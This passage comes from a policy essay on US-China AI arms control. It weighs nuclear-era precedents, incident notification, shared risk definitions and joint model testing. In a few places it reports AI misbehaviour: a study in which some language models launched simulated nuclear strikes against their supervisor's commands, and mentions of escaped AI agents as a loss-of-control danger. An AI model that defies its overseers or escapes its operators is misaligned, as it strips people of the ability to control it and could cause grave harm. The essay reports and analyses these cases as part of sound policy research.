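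| American firms using AI | 22% | Census Bureau survey, up from 18% eight months earlier |

The Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Together the companies earned about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The four largest investors planned to spend almost seven times that annual figure in 2026. Much of this spending is a bet on future income, though some will pay for ordinary cloud computing, and other companies sell AI too.

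More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). This spending suggests that the companies expect to benefit from AI, but it doesn't show how much they expect to gain.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ widely. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American output by only about 1% over the same period. If the gains arrived evenly, a one-year delay would cost a $30 trillion economy about $210 billion a year on the first forecast and $30 billion on the second. The first sum is more than twice what the United States spends each year on its nuclear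 forces, and the second is about a third of that spending. Both sums assume that a limit would delay every use of AI, but a well-designed limit would not delay them all.

Leaders already cite the economic cost of limiting AI. Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the White House accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry and public services. In 2025 China's cabinet set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

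Governments accept commercial losses when they think a rival will lose more. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025 after Washington restricted sales of one of its chips to China. So the cost of limiting AI is not prohibitive in itself. But Washington accepted that loss to stay ahead, and under an agreement with Beijing, American companies would have to give up income for a benefit that China would share.

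### Telling weapons from products

A limit would cost less if it applied only to dangerous uses and inspectors could recognise them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study this problem across 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them. They argue that two variables affect the chances of an agreement.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when uses are hard to tell apart, and they can learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

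| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the best prospects for limits | Warships and combat aircraft: limits with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and spacecraft. Washington therefore wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites, and Moscow refused. By 1971 the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and building larger rockets for space, and American intelligence could easily distinguish them. Washington then dropped its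 demand for inspections, which made SALT I easier to negotiate.

Anti-satellite weapons were hard to ban, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks about a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American satellites, which by then served the armed forces and many businesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone", a situation in which any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more than a government could accept.

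An inspector checking what a data centre's chips are doing might need to examine the AI model, its instructions and its users' requests. These could reveal a company's most valuable methods, its customers' business and the plans of any military unit using the same model.

This argument is persuasive about rules that forbid military AI and allow other uses, but the evidence for a dead zone is weaker than the name suggests. Only five technologies fall into it. They include the motor vehicle, which few governments have wanted to ban, and biotechnology, where states did sign a convention, though a badly flawed one. The anti-satellite talks also suffered from the collapse in US-Soviet relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although Vaynman and Volpe show that the talks had already stalled. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, and their criteria excluded technologies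 that only improve other weapons, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation.

The framework also applies to some fears better than others. An agent that escapes its operators is dangerous whether a bank or an army built it, so a rule against loss of control could cover every project above a certain size, military or civilian. This would remove part of the inspection problem but make the limit more expensive, because it would also restrict commercial work.

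### The peaceful-use bargain

Nuclear technology had a commercial side too. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal panel thought national nuclear plants too dangerous to leave to inspectors. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed an international agency to help countries use nuclear materials for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Eisenhower's programme spread nuclear technology to other countries and relied on promises and inspections to keep it peaceful.

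Some countries that promised to use imported nuclear technology peacefully broke their promises. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India made plutonium in the reactor and exploded it in 1974, calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Dodge and Hochberg cite such leaks as a reason to expect that an AI agreement would spread the technology it was meant to control. They say that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that makes this argument, but the Indian case supports the argument.

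The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the division more formal. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to develop nuclear energy, including by making fissile material. In return, they had to let the agency's inspectors check that none of it went into weapons. The treaty banned diverting the material to weapons rather than producing it, because the same plants could supply both power stations and bomb programmes.

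Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted such close inspection because nuclear technology had few uses. An inspector in a power station learns about reactors but almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that their country was not building a bomb. The commercial stakes were also limited. Even now, nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers.

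A similar bargain for AI might offer countries access to advanced models in return for inspections. But misuse would leave nothing missing for inspectors to find. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, the same model can do legal work and then help with a fraud a few hours later.

### Ozone and other restricted goods

Governments have sometimes restricted widely sold products. The best-known case is chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later banned production. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

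Governments accepted the economic cost of limiting ozone-depleting chemicals before most of the expected harm had occurred. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet settled its cause when negotiators met in Montreal. The case is good evidence that governments can agree to limit a technology even when it is commercially valuable and the science is unfinished.

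The Montreal Protocol on CFCs was easier to achieve than an AI agreement would be. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, got only about 2% of its revenue from them and could hope to sell the substitutes. The US government estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The US would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country had acted, so it had no reason to cheat.

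Unlike AI training runs, CFC emissions can be detected in the air, so inspectors did not need to enter every factory. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air in South Korea and Japan.

Fossil fuels are a closer comparison to AI than CFCs are, because nearly every business depends on them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol that December, but the United States never ratified it. Many of the governments that had banned CFCs could not agree on a similar restriction for fossil fuels, which were used everywhere and expensive to replace.

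Chemical weapons fall in between. Chemicals are essential to the economy, but poison gas had only a minor role in most armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe note that companies, wanting to protect their trade secrets, pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 convention. Governments agreed to rules that let a plant cover sensitive equipment while proving that it was not making weapons. This is an encouraging precedent for protecting AI companies' secrets, though the important part of a model is much harder to cover than equipment in a plant.

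### A limit on the largest training runs

Supporters of an agreement can reply that governments could restrict only the largest training runs and leave companies free to sell the models they already have. Existing models would fill the same role as the substitute chemicals. The rule would bind perhaps a dozen companies, while hospitals, banks and software firms could keep using AI as before.

An industry-wide pause on developing new models might improve developers' finances for a while. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and developing new models is one of its largest expenses. If every competitor had to stop, none would lose customers to a rival's next model. Still, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did too, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus.

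Investors have paid for future AI models as well as current ones. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about 29 times its annualized revenue from the latest quarter, a price that makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It could use much of that capacity to serve customers instead of training models, but a long pause would still destroy a lot of wealth. Now that the shares trade publicly, more savers would lose money.

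The reply is therefore right that a narrow limit would cost much less than a broad one, and it would cost least if it were short. A lasting limit would also delay any medical or scientific advances that require stronger models, and nobody can estimate those well.

Limiting AI may do less political than economic damage. The Korea Times suggests that scepticism about data centres helped the Democrats win November's midterm elections. A president facing such voters might find a limit on the largest projects easier to defend than investors expect.

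### Shared gains and stability

Commercial value may also give rivals a reason to cooperate. If the United States and China both expect to profit from AI, both would lose from a war that cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips, or from an accident that turned the public against the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had no comparable stake in each other's prosperity, since trade between them never exceeded a few billion dollars a year.

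Jervis's account of cooperation supports part of this argument, because larger gains from working together make restraint more attractive. But the gains from getting ahead may grow just as quickly. Trade did not prevent war in 1914, even though Norman Angell had correctly argued a few years earlier that a war between industrial countries would ruin the winners too.

The nuclear power industry is a more modest precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, public opposition threatened reactors far from the Soviet Union, and Italy closed all of its own. In 1989 companies and state operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect each other's power stations and share accident reports. They all wanted to prevent another disaster because any of them might lose business from it. AI companies have a similar interest in preventing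 AI systems from escaping and in sharing lessons from any escapes, but the nuclear operators never asked each other to build fewer reactors.

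## Whether the nuclear comparison helps or misleads

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want governments to act on AI. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero recount that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Sam Altman suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear power plants. These people wanted more caution, but others have used the same history to argue for building AI faster. The comparison could therefore do harm even if it is fairly accurate.

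### The case against nuclear models

In their 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear models raise false hopes of controlling AI. They see three important differences between the technologies:

1. *AI is general-purpose.* Weapons are the most important use of nuclear technology, but most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many military ones will involve planning or logistics.
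2. *AI lacks an excludable input*, meaning something that suppliers can withhold and that a developer cannot do without. Nuclear programmes need plutonium or enriched uranium.
3. *AI's strategic value is graded.* Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI model gives a slight advantage. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but they call it an ambiguous and unproven idea.

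The second difference matters most for treaties. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, which supplies countries that want nuclear energy and refuses those that want bombs. A cartel fails if the refused countries can get what they need elsewhere. Advanced chips come close to being an input that suppliers can withhold, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from one Dutch company. But China has strong reasons to develop its own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Export controls can therefore slow the spread of AI but cannot stop it. Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which helps countries use a widely available technology safely.

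Nuclear materials were also hard to control at first. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy uranium around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because it lacked good ore. The Soviet Union found enough in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and tested a bomb in four. The main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export rules only in the 1970s. Governments had to create much of the control that now looks like a natural feature of the technology, so poor control of chips today doesn't prove that better control is impossible.

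Horowitz and Kahn make a good case against copying the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their argument hardly applies to the hotline or the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which did not depend on keeping anything scarce. Klyman and Piliero also think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they recommend adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement so that governments notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

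In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack warn that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. An official who thinks that coming second means annihilation can justify almost any weapon. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, because they expect AI to disrupt many connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. They think this disruption has already begun with disinformation and political polarisation.

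This is a reasonable warning, although the 2023 statement said only that AI risk should have a similar priority to nuclear war and pandemics, not that AI would work like a bomb. Nuclear winter may be a better comparison for gradual harm, but it has a poor record of changing policy, as the Pentagon's response in 1985 showed.

### Uses that do not need close similarity

Hatz reached a more favourable conclusion in her review. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that drew on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and found 43. They covered the early development of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found three uses for the comparison that did not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

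The nuclear comparison can supply concepts for AI risk, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is based on the logic of nuclear deterrence. Comparing the two also makes it easier to see where the AI version is weaker.

The nuclear comparison can warn of policies that failed. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because they might be counting on a long lead that spies would shorten. This lesson comes from a similarity between the two technologies, but a difference can be just as useful if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

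The nuclear comparison can also make ambitious proposals respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international control, and some researchers cite this history when they propose similar control over AI. The atomic proposals failed, so they are better evidence that governments will discuss such ideas than that governments will adopt them.

Hatz's method probably favoured the comparison. She left out works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or made no recommendations about AI, which would have excluded some critics of the comparison. Her review is good evidence that scholars can use the comparison carefully, but it does not show that politicians do. A president is more likely to remember the name "Manhattan Project" than a lesson about the project's security.

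Kissinger and Allison, writing for politicians, thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities. They stressed that private companies lead AI development, that AI is hard to observe because it is digital, and that it advances too fast for negotiations that take decades. They still considered nuclear history the best guidance available, provided leaders adapted it.

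They used the history to reject some proposals and support others. In their view, Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI repeated nuclear-era ideas that had failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They claimed that no great power had ever given up a new technology when it feared a rival might use that technology to threaten its survival. The closest counterexample is probably the American decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons, but the United States had already developed them and kept its nuclear arsenal.

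They asked less of governments. They wanted Biden and Xi to meet privately, explain how each saw the risks of AI, and appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. In November 2023, a month after the essay appeared, the two leaders met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials had already been preparing the summit, so the essay may have made little difference. But the talks show that people can draw a cautious and practical policy from the nuclear comparison.

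### Caution or a Manhattan Project

An official who hears that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons might imagine a disaster that would ruin both countries, which would make holding back more attractive, or a weapon that would be intolerable in a rival's hands, which would make it less attractive. For the invented race between two governments introduced earlier, the table shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it would do the same, and how this threshold changes if the comparison makes the government more afraid.

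| What the government now fears more | Chance of disaster | Cost of losing the race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 60 | 63% |
| A shared disaster | 20% | 60 | 33% |
| The rival's victory | 12% | 500 | 92% |
| Both | 20% | 500 | 76% |

In the last row the government is more afraid of a disaster than before, yet it needs more trust to hold back. Other numbers would give other results, but the example shows how a sincere warning could backfire.

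US officials often describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025). The Energy Department posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). By autumn 2026 the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* stated, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

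The Genesis Mission was much smaller than its label suggests. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed just over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026. That is about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money, and less than 1% of what the four largest American investors planned to spend that year on data centres and other equipment. The money also pays for using AI in science, not for a government race to superintelligence.

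These examples are weaker evidence of a backfire than they first appear. Trump's order recalled the Manhattan Project as instrumental to victory in the Second World War, so it invoked the bomb's prestige, not its danger. Trump also mostly rejects warnings about AI's dangers, so they can hardly be his reason for racing. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change': Trump Rejects AI Safety Fears* reports that he instead compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and the internet.

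Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, comes closer to the backfire argument. Trump chose him in October to help lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that known and unknown risks grow when the United States is not ahead in AI, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. He sees danger as a reason to go faster, as Szilard did in 1939. But Clayton was talking about risks from adversaries, which he did not need a nuclear comparison to worry about.

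Rivalry with China seems to explain the racing language better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the race as a political argument against regulation, and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Talk of a race is also older than the warnings of 2023. A survey published in January 2019 told Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

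Governments and lawmakers have also shown some caution. At a British summit in November 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend the development of very advanced AI until the government had set safety rules, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*. Lori Trahan, a Democrat working with a Republican colleague on a separate bill, pointed to escaped models and the resignations of safety researchers. Recent events may therefore have done more to prompt these bills than any comparison with nuclear weapons.

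Describing AI development as a race could still provoke one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid pushing it to do so. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that talk of a race is deepening mistrust in both countries. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was now the "main battleground for global technological competition". He might have written this whatever Washington said, but an American official who read it would probably feel less inclined to slow down.

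### Experiments on framing

The most relevant experiment is the 2019 survey *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. GovAI randomly assigned Americans to read different short articles about an arms race with China. One said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Two others warned that a race could lead to catastrophic war. One of these quoted Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

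Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. This is evidence against a backfire, because a warning of catastrophe made readers less keen to compete. But a similar warning quoting Hawking had little effect, so the result may depend on who was quoted or the exact wording. Even among people who favoured cooperation with China, 29% favoured more military investment.

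None of the articles compared AI with nuclear weapons. They also described the race itself as the danger, which makes racing less attractive. Readers warned only that the technology is dangerous must still decide whether the best protection is to stop or to build it first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines the second reaction. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their choices depended on what their opponents did and on fear of falling behind, as well as on their general willingness to take risks. Nuclear language could therefore make people less careful if it makes them feel that they are losing, but the experiment did not test this.

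Other studies measure concern but not what people would do about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion, and that 96% then called it a global priority. Someone could give both answers and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

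Surveys suggest that the public holds both attitudes. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules. They generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found that American opinion broadly matched the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance.

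A better test would give two groups the same account of the dangers of AI, add a nuclear comparison for one group, and ask both whether their country should slow down, negotiate or speed up. It would need to include officials, since they know more about nuclear history than most people and have more reason to think about a rival's next move. It would also need Chinese participants. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, students in China ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, so the comparison might sound exaggerated to them.

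## Which conditions for restraint could be reproduced for AI

Some of the conditions behind Cold War restraint cannot be reproduced for AI. No government can harmlessly demonstrate AI's dangers as vividly as Hiroshima demonstrated those of nuclear weapons, and none could eliminate AI's commercial value. But the superpowers also depended on what they had learned about each other, such as whether the enemy dreaded war too and which acts it would treat as a breach. Governments can try to acquire such knowledge deliberately. Officials and researchers have proposed six main ways to do so, and the talks between Washington and Beijing have touched on most of them.

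### The dialogue and what it can do

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Biden was president. The current series of talks began in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led that session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Within days, Trump and Xi agreed on the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel.

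United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but neither government appears to have published a result by early December. The leaders reached the understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no written statement mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi did not define the guardrails they discussed.

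Attaching AI to the trade talks is convenient because the officials already meet regularly. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the AI talks might stop if the truce collapses. Finance officials also can't speak for either country's armed forces. The two governments agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

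In War on the Rocks, the political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that people should judge the September agreements as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Both governments want to win the AI race, but neither wants AI to start a war by accident, so they can cooperate to prevent accidents while competing over everything else. Limits on AI itself would be much harder, because each government would have to disclose capabilities it would rather hide, and cheating would be difficult to detect in a technology with so many uses. Neither government knows how much military advantage AI will bring, so both are reluctant to give any of it up.

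Lonergan does not expect much from confidence-building measures either. They are unlikely to stop a government that has decided to attack, and negotiating them can become an end in itself. She does see one benefit that lasts even after relations worsen, because once two rivals are used to a practice, such as announcing exercises, a sudden failure to follow it can serve as an early warning.

Her classification fits the September agreements well. The Cold War also suggests that such measures can long precede limits on weapons, since the hotline came nine years before SALT I. That is encouraging for anyone who sees the dialogue as a first step, although nine years is a very long time given the pace of AI development.

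### Incident notification

When something alarming happens, a rival needs to know whether it was an accident or an attack. In their 1971 agreement on accidental launches, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. An uncontrolled AI agent in a military network could cause similar alarm.

Chernobyl is a precedent for reporting civilian accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments opened a convention for signature that required members to give prompt notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries.

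The closest thing to an AI crisis between the United States and China was a false intelligence report in spring 2026. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

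An incident channel would not have prevented this, because Washington could not report a mistake it had not noticed. If the boarding had gone ahead, it might have helped afterwards. Such a channel would be most useful if officials could send a message before they knew the full story. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* suggests that a government might say an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

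A government has to learn of an AI incident before it can notify the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. American reporting rules are still a mix of state laws and voluntary promises. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it is unclear whether this would cover an agent that escaped inside a developer's own systems.

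It also matters who receives the message. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

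Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly. Sending it to them directly would bypass the officials who are afraid to answer, but it would leave two busy politicians to interpret a technical report.

Even a quick message might not convince anyone, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. To be believed, a government reporting a real accident might have to hand over the agent's records or help the victim shut the agent down, and either could expose secrets. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

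By December the two governments had agreed to set up the channel, but had not said publicly what counts as an incident. Huxiu reports that they still disagreed about who decides what is a serious threat to national security. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the channel.

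### A common vocabulary of risk

Agreed definitions would help with the most basic part of shared threat perception, which is rough agreement about what would cause the disaster. SALT I worked partly because its negotiators defined a long-range missile, but their failure to define a heavy missile contributed to years of argument.

In 1990 international agencies introduced a scale for rating nuclear events, from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident such as Chernobyl. It lets officials in different countries describe an event in the same terms, but the country where the event happens usually assigns the rating. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Japan's regulators first rated the accident a 4, then raised it to a 5 within a week and a 7 a month after the earthquake.

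Beijing may be considering something similar. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November round could start by classifying and grading AI risks. The two sides would discuss which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They could then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The article is more specific than anything the two governments have announced, and its emphasis on loss of control suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese side take that danger seriously.

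Governments can also agree on a term but disagree about what it means. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise they might use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. For example, one could require an officer to approve each target, while the other could require only that an officer be able to cancel an attack within ten seconds.

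The two sides could test a definition by separately applying it to the same past events. Officials could grade the July attack on Hugging Face, the breach of the Australian health portal and the false report about the cargo ship, and then compare their answers. If they disagreed about incidents that were already over, they would be unlikely to agree during a new one. The test would cost almost nothing and reveal few secrets, although U.S. officials might be reluctant to discuss the ship.

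### Joint demonstrations and tests

A joint test would let both governments see the same evidence, so neither would have to take the other's word for it. The best Cold War precedent for such a test settled a dispute about measurement.

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and did not ratify it. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from distant earthquake sensors, and these estimates depended on the local rock. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. They lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed how powerful the explosion was. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1990, 98 to 0.

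*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this experiment and describes the risks of an AI version. Safety research sometimes makes models more capable, and the weaker side might learn more than the stronger one. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons themselves involve secrets, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that work on verifying AI agreements and on shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals.

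Shared testing protocols would be the closest match to the cables used to measure the yield of underground nuclear tests. American and Chinese scientists could each test the same open-weight model with the same written method and see whether their results matched. Neither side would have to reveal a private model. They would learn whether they could trust each other's measurements, but not how dangerous the best models are.

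Simulated crises could be another kind of demonstration. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Models may act differently when they advise real officers than they do in these games, but officers from both countries could run the games together. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war.

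As of December, American and Chinese government teams were not known to have tested a model together. Bessent had promised only to exchange testing practices. A network of government AI institutes has run joint tests since 2024, but China was not a founding member. The biggest obstacle to joint testing is probably Trump's wish to keep American and Chinese AI development separate.

### Shared scientific assessment

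Scientists from both countries could narrow the dispute over the odds of disaster, or at least describe it to both governments in the same way. The unofficial Pugwash Conferences did this for nuclear weapons. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested that sealed, automatic earthquake sensors could help police a ban on underground tests. In a letter to Kennedy that December, Khrushchev offered to accept a few of them on Soviet territory. The offer did not save the complete test ban, because the two leaders still disagreed about inspections. In 1964 the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann told another Pugwash meeting that missile defences would feed the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, and the two countries did not sign the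 ABM Treaty until 1972.

The Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, so they could not speak entirely freely. But the government trusted those it allowed to go, so they could carry ideas back to it. Independent critics might have spoken more frankly but had no influence on the government.

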